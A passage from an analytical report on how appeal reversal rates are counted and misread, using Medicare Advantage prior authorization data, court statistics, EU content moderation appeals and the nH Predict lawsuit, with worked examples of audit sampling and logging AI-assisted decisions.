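Two contracts run by the insurer Select Health show the opposite pattern, with different reversal rates per appeal but the same rate per denial. For non-urgent requests in 2025, Select Health's *2025 Medicare-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 147 approvals from 152 appeals, or 97%. Its *2025 Medicare-H2246 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, for a smaller contract, lists 7 from 8, or 88%. The first contract had 2,461 denials and the second had 117, so 6.0% of denials were reversed under each.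 If one more of the eight appeals had failed, the smaller contract's rate per appeal would have been 75%.

### Cases, people and issues

The numerator and denominator must also count the same unit, which, as with agreement, can be the whole request or each item in it. If a plan denies four items in one request and reverses one of those denials on appeal, it has partly reversed one request out of one, or reversed one item out of four. When CMS designed a more detailed collection of Medicare Advantage data, several commenters asked to report each claim as a whole to reduce the work. CMS insisted on one line per item or service because one record per claim would hide what happened to each part.

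Repeated appeals create a similar problem. Suppose patients appeal 100 denials and the plan reverses 70. The other 30 go automatically to the independent reviewer, who reverses 5 more. The plan's own reversal rate is 70%, and 75% of the appealed denials end in a reversal. But the two levels together decided 130 appeals, so the rate per appeal is 75 ÷ 130, or 58%. All three figures are correct, so a report that gives only one has to state what it counts.

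Courts have the same difficulty, because one written opinion may settle the appeals of several defendants from a joint trial. Newman counted opinions, while the official statistics counted cases. Together with the other choices, this produced four rates for the same court over roughly the same two years:

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and orders that reversed wholly or partly, or remanded | 491 of 2,025 | 24% |
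| Those that reversed in whole | 300 of 2,025 | 15% |
| Cases reversed or remanded, in official statistics | 346 of 2,812 | 12% |
| Reversing opinions and orders, as a share of all cases the trial courts closed | 491 of 38,681 | 1% |

The official count also includes appeals from government agencies, which Newman left out. These differences don't explain the whole gap. Even after adding the category "other", Newman found only 429 cases in the official statistics, fewer than the 491 reversals in the court's own opinions and orders.

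The court reversed in 46% of its 1,002 published opinions and in 3% of its 1,023 unpublished orders, so a researcher who read only the published opinions would have greatly overestimated its overall reversal rate. An organisation that studies only appeals with a full written ruling, because they are easier to analyse, risks the same mistake.

### How long to wait

Recent decisions nearly always look better than old ones, because many of their appeals are still pending. Suppose the plan issues 1,000 denials every month and eventually reverses 60 of them. It has reversed none by the end of the month of the denial, 10 after one more month, 30 after two, 50 after three and all 60 after four. At the end of June, the quality team calculates the share of each month's denials that the plan has reversed so far. The right-hand column shows the results if the plan had started using an AI system in April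 and the number of denials eventually reversed had doubled.

| Month of denial | Nothing has changed | Reversals have doubled since April |
|---|---|---|
| January | 6% | 6% |
| February | 6% | 6% |
| March | 5% | 5% |
| April | 3% | 6% |
| May | 1% | 2% |
| June | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, the plan seems to improve every month from March, although nothing has changed. In the right-hand column, April looks no worse than January, and May looks better than either, even though the decisions are getting worse.

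The remedy is to group denials by month of issue and compare the groups at the same age. Two months after issue, the plan had reversed 3% of January's denials but 6% of April's, so the doubling is visible by the end of June. The drawback is that nobody can calculate a four-month rate for June's denials until the end of October.

Dividing June's reversals by June's denials avoids the wait for appeals but mixes two groups of decisions. June's 60 reversals all concern denials from February to May. If the plan issues 2,000 denials in June instead of 1,000, this rate drops from 6% to 3%, whatever the quality of the new denials. Newman's 1% also combines appeals with trial court cases from the same two years. Accounting for the lag would still give about 1%, because the trial courts closed similar numbers of cases each year.

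A rate per appeal can also be misleading if it leaves out undecided appeals. Appeals that only need a missing document may take a week, and disputed ones may take months. The first results for any month will then include too many quick appeals, most of which succeed.

The waiting period has to cover the time allowed to file an appeal and the time needed to decide it. Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin that reviews social media platforms' decisions, accepts disputes about posts removed in the previous six months and takes up to three months to decide, so it may overturn a January removal as late as October.

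### The American reporting rule

The federal rule on prior authorization figures, under which insurers first reported in 2026, leaves several of these choices open, including the denominator for the percentage of requests approved after appeal. CMS's optional template, *Prior Authorization Metrics Reporting* (July 2026 version), gives the "expected" denominator as the number of appeals decided. Its sample insurer receives 50,000 requests, denies 10,000, decides 5,000 appeals and approves 3,000 of those, for a reported rate of 60%.

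Some of the first reports used a denominator other than the number of appeals. Hawaii's Medicaid agency reported that 0.1% of standard requests were approved after appeal (Med-QUEST, 2026). Large Medicaid insurers approved between 22% and 81% of appeals, so Hawaii's figure is almost certainly a share of all 122,333 standard requests. That would mean about 120 approvals, but the figure does not show how many people appealed. KFF excluded one Californian insurer from its appeal figures because that insurer had not used appeals as the denominator either.

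The choice of denominator can also greatly change a related measure, the percentage of requests approved after an extended review. One version of Select Health's *2025 Medicaid CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* divides 104 such approvals by 136 requests and reports 76%. Another version divides the same 104 approvals by all 26,004 standard requests and reports 0%. Both versions print the counts, so a reader can see why the percentages differ. Acentra Health's *CMS Prior Authorization Metrics Report Output*, which covers West Virginia's Medicaid programme, shows 0 approvals from 0 appeals, so a reader can see that there were no appeals to reject.

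The rule makes publishing appeal results optional for expedited requests, where waiting may endanger the patient, and most large insurers did not publish them. The rule's single percentage for all services can also hide large differences between services. In the traditional Medicare figures above, 28.7% of all appeals succeeded, but 63.9% of equipment appeals did. The overall percentage can also change when the mix of services changes, even if every department decides as before.

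Massachusetts collected counts by service from insurers in 2025. It then banned prior authorization for a range of in-network services, including some that generated many requests and were nearly always approved. A single percentage for all services could not have identified these high-volume, high-approval services.

CMS's April draft rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Interoperability Standards* (2026), would fill some of the gaps by requiring insurers to report counts, include appeal results for expedited requests, and use decided appeals as the denominator. It would still combine internal and external appeals in one figure, let insurers leave out undecided appeals, and require no breakdown by service.

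The wording also mixes units, because the numerator is the number of requests whose denial was overturned, while the denominator is the number of decided appeals. In the example with two levels of appeal, 75 requests end in approval and 25 in denial, but there are 130 appeals, so the two published percentages would add up to only 77%. CMS expects them to add up to 100%, which requires insurers to count appeals in both the numerator and the denominator.

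### Why 67% is not a fall from 80.7%

KFF collected the first reports and found that Medicare Advantage insurers had overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. Its figure for 2024 was 80.7%, so it is tempting to conclude that insurers became stricter on appeal or that their first decisions improved. The two figures measure different things:

| | 80.7% for 2024 | 67% for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Standard and expedited | Standard only |
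| Insurers | All that reported to CMS | Six large ones, with 69% of members |
| Appeals | First appeal, to the insurer | All levels, under CMS guidance |
| Averaging | Total reversals ÷ total appeals | Insurers' percentages, weighted by membership |
| Source | Counts submitted to CMS, which checks them | Percentages on insurers' own websites |

The averaging method alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose two plans have a million members each. One decides 9,000 appeals and reverses 90% of them, while the other decides 1,000 and reverses 40%. Together they reverse 8,500 of 10,000 appeals, or 85%. An average weighted by membership gives 65%, because the second plan counts as much as the first even though it decided far fewer appeals.

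Kaiser Permanente resembles the second plan. In 2024 it had the fewest requests per member of the large insurers, and its members appealed only 1.6% of its denials, so it contributed little to the 80.7%. In 2025 it overturned 40% of appealed denials, the lowest share among the six insurers. KFF weighted that share by Kaiser's membership, which was the best option it had without counts.

Including later appeals probably lowers the 2025 figure as well. Independent reviewers see only denials that the insurer has already upheld once, and in the invented example, including their decisions lowered the rate from 70% to 58%. But CMS seems to have added its instruction to combine all levels of appeal only in early 2026, so some insurers may not have followed it.

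The same comparison would suggest that denials rose from 7.7% to 12% of requests. Weighting by membership affects this comparison too, because it gives UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, more influence on the average than weighting by requests does. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests but received only one per member, while Elevance denied 4.2% and received three per member. Only the 2025 counts from the older series, compiled in the same way as the 2024 counts, can show whether either rate really changed.

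### Content moderation in the European Union

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media users can appeal moderation decisions outside the courts, either by complaining to the platform or by taking the dispute to a certified independent body. The European Commission reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, dates that count to 17 February 2026.

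*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's private analysis of the platforms' own reports, gives a higher rate for the second half of 2025. Of 45.3 million decided complaints, 17.7 million (39%) led to a full or partial reversal. This figure covers six months instead of two years, and only the platforms that disclosed outcomes, so it does not prove that reversals became more common. Both rates use appeals as the denominator, so they don't measure what share of all removals the platforms reversed.

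An independent body's reversal rate depends heavily on how it counts disputes in which the platform fails to cooperate. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed post. If the post does not arrive within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision for the user without having seen it. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists 1,193 platform decisions upheld after review, 1,714 overturned after review and 7,378 default decisions in the year to March 2026. The centre overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed. With the defaults included, it ruled for the user in 88% of disputes, but most of those rulings were defaults, which did not assess whether the platform had applied its rules correctly.

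The centre uses 59% as its headline figure and shows the defaults separately, which is the right way to report them. News coverage of its first report included the defaults. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2025 that the centre had ruled for users in more than three-quarters of its decisions, about two-thirds of them by default. Excluding defaults, the rate was a little over half. A reader who compared "three-quarters" with the later 59% would see a fall, but the share overturned after review had probably risen slightly.

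Even without the defaults, the remaining cases are not typical of all disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the centre can often open the link and judge the post itself when a user complains that a platform has left harmful content online. It cannot do that for a deleted post or a suspended account. As a result, posts left online make up about three-quarters of the reviewed decisions but only 39% of eligible disputes, while suspended accounts make up less than 5% of reviewed decisions but 44% of disputes.

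The centre overturned 63% of the decisions to leave posts online, 52% of the removals and 35% of the suspensions that it reviewed. Weighting those rates by each type's share of eligible disputes lowers the overall figure from 59% to about 49%. The weighted figure holds only if the few suspensions the centre could review resemble the thousands it couldn't.

A few complainants can also dominate such a figure. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on media and digital safety brought roughly half of the reviewed disputes about posts left online, and the centre overturned 68% of the decisions they challenged. They chose posts they thought broke the rules, often in languages that the platforms moderate poorly, so their results reflect known weak spots. Reporting the number of complainants alongside the number of disputes would let readers see how concentrated the disputes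 are.

Finally, the centre cannot force a platform to comply. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from these three organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. If a reversal means that the original decision changed, many of the centre's "overturned" decisions are not reversals. A log therefore needs separate dates for the ruling and the change it ordered.

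### Attributing a reversal to AI

None of these figures separates decisions made with AI from the rest. CMS's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* comes close to a usable log for Medicare Advantage. It links every appeal to the first decision by number and records dates, outcomes, reasons and the reviewer's qualifications. It also records whether an outside vendor took part, but this doesn't show whether AI was used, since a vendor may supply doctors instead of software and an insurer may run its own software. Commenters asked for a field on whether AI played a part in the decision, and CMS replied that it would consider further fields in future updates. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI.

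The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms to tell users about any automated means they used in reaching a decision. But platforms give this information when they act, before any appeal, so it has to be linked to appeal outcomes to measure how often automated decisions are reversed.

A yes-or-no field for AI would not be enough either. The plan reversed its denial for the woman with the broken hip because of new evidence, so the AI's advice may have been reasonable on the file as it stood. To tell such cases apart, the plan's log needs at least these fields:

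| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Decision number, repeated on every resubmission and appeal | Links the reversal to the first decision |
| Items requested, approved and denied at each stage | Shows partial reversals |
| Dates of the request, decision, appeal, ruling and actual change | Allows comparison at the same age |
| AI system, version and exact output | Shows what it advised, and separates old versions from new |
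| Time at which the reviewer opened the output | Shows whether the advice could have influenced the decision |
| Reviewer's provisional decision before seeing the output, if any | Shows whether the advice changed it |
| Reviewer's final decision and reasons | Shows whether the reviewer followed the advice |
| Documents on file at the first decision and at the appeal | Identifies new evidence |
| Reason for the reversal | Separates missed facts and misread rules from new evidence, settlements and defaults |

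With these fields, the plan can identify the reversals in which the AI recommended denial, the physician saw the recommendation and followed it, and the appeal found a mistake that was visible in the original file. If the physician first marked the request as approved and changed the decision after reading the AI's output, the advice very probably caused the denial. If the AI recommended approval and the physician overrode that recommendation, the reversal counts against the physician.

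Most files will have no provisional decision, and the plan cannot tell from the log what the physician would have done alone. It can estimate the overall effect of the AI's recommendation by withholding it on a random share of requests. It should then compare reversals per request as well as per denial, because the recommendation may change how many requests physicians deny. Suppose physicians without the recommendation deny 1,000 of 10,000 requests, and the plan later reverses 60 of those denials. With the recommendation, they deny 2,000 of another 10,000, and the plan reverses 100. Reversals per denial fall from 6% to 5%, which a vendor might present as an improvement, but reversals per request rise from 0.6% to 1% and the number of denials doubles.

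## What reversals say about decisions nobody appealed

In June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients receive nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the ones appealed. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services.

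The other 82% of denials stood because nobody appealed them. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, concludes from the successful appeals in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that the initial decisions "were often wrong". HHS OIG infers only that insurers denied "some enrollees" medically necessary care. It describes the unappealed denials as a concern but does not estimate how many were wrong. This caution is justified because people do not choose at random which denials to appeal.

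### Reversal rates for three kinds of care

The inspector general published a companion report on two more intensive kinds of care, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide the intensive therapy that the woman with the broken hip asked for, and long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions at once. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) sets the results of both reports beside the average amount that traditional Medicare paid for each kind of stay in 2023:

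| | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment per stay | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appealed denials overturned | 95% | 43% | 36% |

Individual insurers differed widely. For rehabilitation, the share of appealed denials that they overturned ranged from 14% to 86%.

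The contractor naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the nursing facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves and 9% when they used other contractors. When people appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97%. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its own nursing facility denials that were appealed, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

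### Why some people appeal and others do not

People tend to appeal when they expect to win, know how to do it and have enough at stake. The economist Steven Shavell built a theory of appeals on the first and last of these. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, assumes that the losing side usually has some idea whether the court made a mistake, while the appeals court can find out only by examining the case. Leaving the choice to the loser therefore directs the appeals court's effort to the decisions most likely to be wrong. In its simplest form, an appeal is worthwhile if

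probability of reversal × value of reversal > cost of the appeal

In one of Shavell's examples, a reversal is worth $250,000 and an appeal costs $100,000. With a 15% chance of reversal, the expected value of the reversal is $37,500, less than the cost of appealing, so the case should end without an appeal. The break-even chance is 40%. If a reversal were worth $500,000, the break-even chance would fall to 20%, and weaker cases would be appealed.

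The three kinds of care fit this prediction. As the value of the stay rises, people appeal a larger share of denials and win a smaller share of appeals. But there are only three, and they differ in other ways. Insurers denied more than half of the requests for the two more expensive kinds, and they may defend those denials harder because more money is at stake.

If every patient with a wrong denial appealed and nobody else did, all appeals would succeed and all uncontested decisions would be right. A reversal rate near 100% would then be reassuring about the decisions nobody appealed. Cheap appeals lower the reversal rate. About three quarters of appeals in American courts fail, but Shavell points out that people who appeal do not pay the court's costs or the other side's, which encourages them to bring too many, so the low success rate is not evidence that trial judges are more accurate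 than insurers.

The theory's assumptions about what people know fit health insurance less well. A denial letter may state only that a stay is not medically necessary, and the patient would need the coverage rule and the hospital records to judge whether that is true. Cost alone doesn't explain why so few people appeal. With $16,000 at stake, even a 5% chance of winning is worth $800, which would pay for several hours of a hospital employee's time. Yet people did not appeal 82% of nursing facility denials. Some may not have known they could appeal, and others may have been too ill or already gone home, so the lack of an appeal is poor evidence that the insurer was right.

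The best-known model of which disputes reach a ruling comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who published *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* in 1984. In their model, the plaintiff wins at trial if the case is stronger than a fixed legal standard. Neither side knows exactly how strong the case is, so each makes its own estimate of the plaintiff's chances. If settling costs nothing, they go to trial only when

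(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > combined cost of a trial

Suppose $16,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $1,000. The two sides settle unless the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than 12.5 percentage points higher than the defendant's. In a one-sided case, both sides put that chance near 0%, or both put it near 100%, so the gap is small and they settle. In a close case, slightly different readings of the same evidence can produce a large gap.

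The cases that go to trial are therefore mostly close ones. As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50%, however many plaintiffs had strong cases. This result requires both sides to be equally well informed and to have the same amount at stake. If a defendant also fears setting a precedent, it will settle more of the cases it might lose, and plaintiffs will win fewer than half of the trials that remain.

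Under the model, half of the appeals to an outside judge could succeed whether 5% or 40% of a health plan's initial denials were wrong. The model does not predict a 50% success rate for appeals to the plan itself, because the plan is both the opposing party and the judge. Concessions are also counted differently, since a lawsuit that settles drops out of the trial statistics, while a plan that gives way on an appeal records an overturned denial.

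KFF suggests that insurers may concede so many appeals over nursing facilities to protect their plans' star ratings, Medicare's published measure of plan quality. If an insurer upholds a denial, the case goes to the independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to concede nearly all of them. The 95% would then mostly reflect how few denials the insurer considered worth defending. Many of the conceded denials may have been wrong, but an insurer could also concede a sound one to avoid risking its rating.

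### The range that appeal results allow

Appeal results set limits on how many denials were wrong. The inspector general's percentages imply 1,200 denials and 216 appeals per 10,000 nursing facility requests. Insurers overturned about 205 of the appealed denials and upheld 11, and nobody appealed the other 984.

Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. If all 984 uncontested denials were right, 205 of the 1,200 denials were wrong, or 17%. If all 984 were wrong, the total is 1,189, or 99%. In general:

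lowest share wrong = appeal rate × share of appeals that succeed

highest share wrong = 1 − appeal rate × share of appeals that fail

The gap between the two limits always equals the share of denials that nobody appealed, here 82 percentage points. A larger study of the same kind would not narrow it, because information about the unappealed denials would still be missing. The economist Charles Manski developed limits of this sort for surveys in which some people do not answer.

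If we assume that people mostly appeal the denials that look most clearly wrong, the share of unappealed denials that would be reversed on review should be no higher than the reversal rate among appealed ones.

| Per 10,000 requests | Nursing facility | Rehabilitation facility | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,200 | 5,400 | 6,500 |
| Appeals | 216 | 1,674 | 2,340 |
| Overturned | 205 | 720 | 842 |
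| Lowest share of denials that were wrong | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Highest share | 99% | 82% | 77% |
| Highest share if uncontested denials are no worse | 95% | 43% | 36% |

The reversal rates of 95%, 43% and 36% differ widely, but the lowest possible error rates are nearly the same. Nursing facility denials could be far less reliable than the others or only slightly less. With the extra assumption, a low reversal rate is more informative than a high one because it sets a lower cap on the error rate. The error rate for long-term hospitals can be at most 36%, while the 95% cap for nursing facilities rules out almost nothing.

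The assumption would fail if the people with the strongest cases were also the least able to appeal. A patient with dementia and no family nearby may need a nursing facility more than most patients but be less likely to contest a denial. In that case the uncontested denials could be worse than the appealed ones, and only the wider limits would hold.

### The claim of a 90% error rate

The most widely repeated error rate for an AI system in this field comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth and naviHealth. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealth covered less than three weeks of Lokken's care in a nursing facility in July 2022, and the family then paid for about a year of further care.

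The case concerns nH Predict, naviHealth's tool for estimating how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate a length of stay and discharge date. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate".

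The complaint bases the 90% figure on a reversal rate, alleging that more than 90% of denials "are reversed" through internal appeals or by federal administrative judges. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure covers only the denials that somebody challenged. Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry, so the company's defenders are not the only ones who make this point.

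The complaint also puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%. Its two figures together are consistent with almost any error rate, since the formulas above give a minimum of 0.18% and a maximum of 99.98%. The 0.2% comes from a KFF study of a different market, the plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. The inspector general's appeal rate of 18% is much more relevant and gives the range of 17% to 99%.

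A 90% error rate among denials is within that range, so the appeal results do not rule it out. But it would mean that 1,080 of the 1,200 denials were wrong. Appeals account for only 205 of these, so 875 of the 984 denials that nobody appealed, or 89%, would also have to be wrong.

The plaintiffs attribute the low appeal rate to patients' poor health and lack of knowledge and money. If those obstacles are unrelated to the strength of a case, the people who appeal are close to a random sample of everyone with a denial, and their reversal rate is a fair estimate for the rest. But doctors and hospitals appeal too, and a doctor with time for one appeal will probably choose the denial that looks easiest to overturn.

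Even if 90% of the denials were wrong, that would not be the model's error rate. NaviHealth approved 86% of nursing facility requests, so if all of its denials were wrong and all of its approvals were right, 14% of its decisions would be wrong. The inspector general counted requests for admission, whereas much of the complaint is about UnitedHealth ending payment partway through a stay. nH Predict estimates a number of days, so the direct way to measure its accuracy would be to compare its estimates with how long patients turned out to need care.

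The plaintiffs would also dispute the assumption that upheld denials were right. Two of them, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, lost several appeals, and according to the complaint, neither was ready to go home.

No court has yet decided whether the 90% figure is correct. In February 2025 the judge let the breach of contract claims proceed and dismissed others because federal Medicare law overrides them (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents about how it uses AI to process insurance claims (ArentFox Schiff, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*).

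The plaintiffs still need the court's permission to represent other patients in a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask for it and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates are now uncertain. At a hearing on 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for the later steps, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). In October, the latest filing on Georgetown Law's litigation tracker was another scheduling order, dated 18 September, and the tracker listed no ruling on the class action.

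### What a random sample of denials found

Finding out how many denials are wrong requires a sample that does not depend on who appealed. The inspector general used such a sample in a 2022 report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*. The office randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers during one week of June 2019. Coding experts, and physicians when a case needed medical judgement, checked the denials against Medicare's coverage rules.

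About 13% of the denied requests met the rules. With 250 files, the margin of error is roughly 4 percentage points. In some of these cases, the insurer had applied a stricter condition than Medicare does, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. In others, it had asked for documents it did not need.

Reversal rates around that time were about six times the share of denials that were wrong. An earlier report from the same office found that insurers overturned 75% of appealed denials between 2014 and 2016, when people appealed only about 1% of denials. For 2023, Potter gives a reversal rate of more than 80% and an appeal rate of about 12%. A patient group could have truthfully said that at least three quarters of appeals succeeded, even though only about one denial in eight was wrong.

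The 13% covers all denials, and the share of unappealed denials that were wrong depends on how many people appealed. Out of 100 denials, 13 would be wrong. If people appeal 12 and win about 10, only about 3 of the remaining 88 are wrong, or less than 4%. If they appeal just one and win it, 12 of the remaining 99 are wrong, or 12%. The reversal rate can be far above the true error rate whether appeals catch most mistakes or almost none.

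We also cannot apply the 13% to nursing facility denials in 2024. If every overturned denial was wrong, at least 17% of nursing facility denials were wrong. The difference could be due to chance in the 2019 sample. Nursing facility denials may be wrong more often than the average denial, or insurers may have become less accurate between 2019 and 2024. Insurers may also have overturned some nursing facility denials that were right, which would make the 17% too high.

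### Auditing uncontested denials

An organisation can run the same kind of check on its own decisions. Suppose a plan with the numbers in the nursing facility example picks 200 of its 984 uncontested denials at random. Experts who took no part in the original decisions review them and find that 30, or 15%, were wrong, which suggests that about 148 of the 984 were wrong. Adding the 205 denials that the plan overturned on appeal gives about 353 wrong denials out of 1,200, or 29%.

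error rate of denials = (overturned denials + uncontested denials × share of audited denials that were wrong) ÷ all denials

The usual formula gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points for the 15%. The number of wrong uncontested denials is therefore plausibly between about 100 and 200, and the error rate for all denials between 25% and 33%. With the appeals alone, the range was 17% to 99%. If each file takes 45 minutes, the plan needs 150 hours of work to narrow the range this much.

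The auditors should not know which decisions people appealed. The plan can mix in some appealed denials without marking them, which also tests whether overturned denials were wrong and upheld ones right. The plan must also decide whether the auditors may ask for more records. If a patient never appealed, the file may lack evidence that an appeal would have added, such as a physiotherapist's letter, so auditors who read only the existing file may accept a denial that an appeal would have overturned.

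As with agreement samples, the plan can audit extra cases of a type that it particularly wants to understand. Suppose that 200 of the 984 uncontested denials came after the plan installed a new version of its AI system, and that it audits 100 denials from each period:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested denials | 784 | 200 |
| Denials audited | 100 | 100 |
| Found wrong | 12 | 27 |
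| Denials that each audited file represents | 7.84 | 2 |
| Estimated wrong denials | 94 | 54 |

The fourth row gives the sampling weights, which are each group's size divided by the number of files audited from it. The weighted estimate is 94 + 54 = 148 wrong denials, or 15%, whereas the plan would report 19.5% without the weights. The weighted estimate's margin of error is 5.4 points, slightly wider than before, but the plan now has good evidence that denials became less accurate after the new version arrived, although something else may have changed at the same time.

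Weights are just as necessary when a plan sends its most suspicious files for audit. Such audits find more mistakes for the same effort, but the share of files they find wrong is a poor guide to the error rate across the whole workload unless every file had a known chance of selection. No weight can account for files that had no chance of selection, so the plan needs to draw at least a few from those that look safe.

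The usual margin-of-error formula fails when an audit finds no mistakes. If experts check 60 uncontested denials and find none wrong, the formula gives a margin of zero, but nearly 5% of all uncontested denials could still be wrong. At that rate, a sample of 60 would include no wrong denials about one time in twenty.

Many existing reviews of denials check something narrower than whether the denial was correct. HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply* recommends that the plan improve its quarterly reviews of denial notices, including by verifying that people with suitable expertise made the denials. A plan could pass that check every quarter even if its qualified staff kept misreading the same coverage rule.

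### Auditing approvals

A patient has no reason to appeal when a health plan wrongly approves a request, so reversal rates in health insurance contain almost no information about approvals. The same is true of favorable decisions wherever only the person subject to the decision can appeal. American prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so a reversal rate for criminal verdicts omits nearly all the wrongful acquittals that Spencer tried to estimate. Content moderation is a partial exception, because someone who objects to a post can contest a platform's decision to leave it up.

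In the nursing facility example, the plan approves 8,800 of its 10,000 requests. Suppose it audits 200 approvals at random and finds that 10 did not meet the rules:

| | Decisions | Estimated wrong | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed denials | 216 | 205 | Appeal results |
| Uncontested denials | 984 | 148 | 30 of 200 audited |
| Approvals | 8,800 | 440 | 10 of 200 audited |
| All decisions | 10,000 | 793 | |

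The estimated error rate is 29% for denials, 5% for approvals, and 7.9% overall. Wrong approvals still outnumber wrong denials because the plan approves far more requests than it denies. Someone who looked only at appeals would have found 205 of the nearly 800 mistakes, all of them wrong denials, which hurt patients.

The estimate for approvals is also the least precise. Each audited approval represents 44 decisions, so finding one more mistake would add 44 to the estimated total. The 95% range is about 170 to 710 wrong approvals, which accounts for most of the uncertainty in the overall error rate. The plan should audit more approvals next if it wants a more precise overall rate, or more denials if it cares mainly about patients who were refused care. In either case, it should publish the two error rates separately.

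Approvals most need an audit when software issues them automatically, because if the software began approving stays that the rules exclude, neither the override rate nor the reversal rate would show it.

The US Social Security Act requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability approvals made by state offices before paying them, and to concentrate on those most likely to be wrong. This focus is a sensible way to prevent mistaken payments, but it means the error rate among reviewed cases would overstate the rate for all approvals unless the agency weighted the results.

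### When AI drafts the appeal

Patients can now use AI as well. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026), a *Time* article, presents it as a way to fight back against insurers' AI. A tool that reads the denial letter and drafts a reply may reduce an afternoon's work to a few minutes. By Shavell's reasoning, when appealing takes less effort, cases with a smaller chance of success become worth pursuing. The tool may also help people with strong cases who did not know how to present them.

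The reversal rate can then change a great deal even if the plan decides every request exactly as before. Return to the 1,200 denials, of which 353 were wrong, and suppose that patients start using such tools. The table compares the old position with three things that might happen:

| | Appeals | Overturned | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 216 | 205 | 95% | 17% |
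| More people of every kind appeal | 600 | 263 | 44% | 22% |
| The same people appeal, and persuasive letters also overturn half of the right denials among the new appeals | 600 | 426 | 71% | 36% |
| The tool encourages mainly people with wrong denials | 336 | 305 | 91% | 25% |

In the second row, another 384 people appeal. They are typical of those who previously did not appeal, so only 15% of them, about 58, were wrongly denied. Reversals fall from 95% to 44% of appeals but rise from 17% to 22% of denials. The same 353 denials are wrong in every row, so it would be a mistake for the plan to cite the fall as proof that its first decisions had improved, or for a patient group to cite the rise as proof that they had become worse.

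The third row adds the effect of better-written appeal letters. Of the 384 new appeals, 326 are against denials that were right, and the plan overturns half of these, perhaps because the letters are convincing or because its staff cannot keep up with the volume. The plan now reverses 426 denials, more than the 353 that were wrong. The minimum error rate calculated from appeals would be 36%, above the true rate of 29%, because the calculation counts every overturned denial as wrong.

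In the last row, the tool compares the denial with the coverage rule and advises people with weak cases not to appeal. Another 120 people appeal, 100 of them against wrong denials. The reversal rate per appeal hardly changes, but the plan corrects nearly 50% more mistakes.

A plan that published only its reversal rate per appeal would show a steep fall in the second row and almost no change in the last, although more patients got the right answer in both. Publishing the appeal rate too would at least show that more people had begun to appeal. The plan could also ask people whether they used AI, but many would not answer, and those who did might have had stronger or weaker cases to begin with. A random audit of all denials avoids the problem because its sample does not depend on who appeals. Apart from sampling error, it would find 29% of denials wrong in every row.

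## What a reversal proves about the first decision

The range of 17% to 99% for wrong nursing facility denials rests on the assumption that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. But an appeal is a second decision on the same case, often made with different evidence, rules and incentives, so it may overturn a first decision that was right or uphold one that was wrong.

### Reversals without a mistake

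In the hip case, the plan reversed its refusal because new evidence arrived. It could have reversed the same refusal for other reasons, none of which requires a mistake by the first physician:

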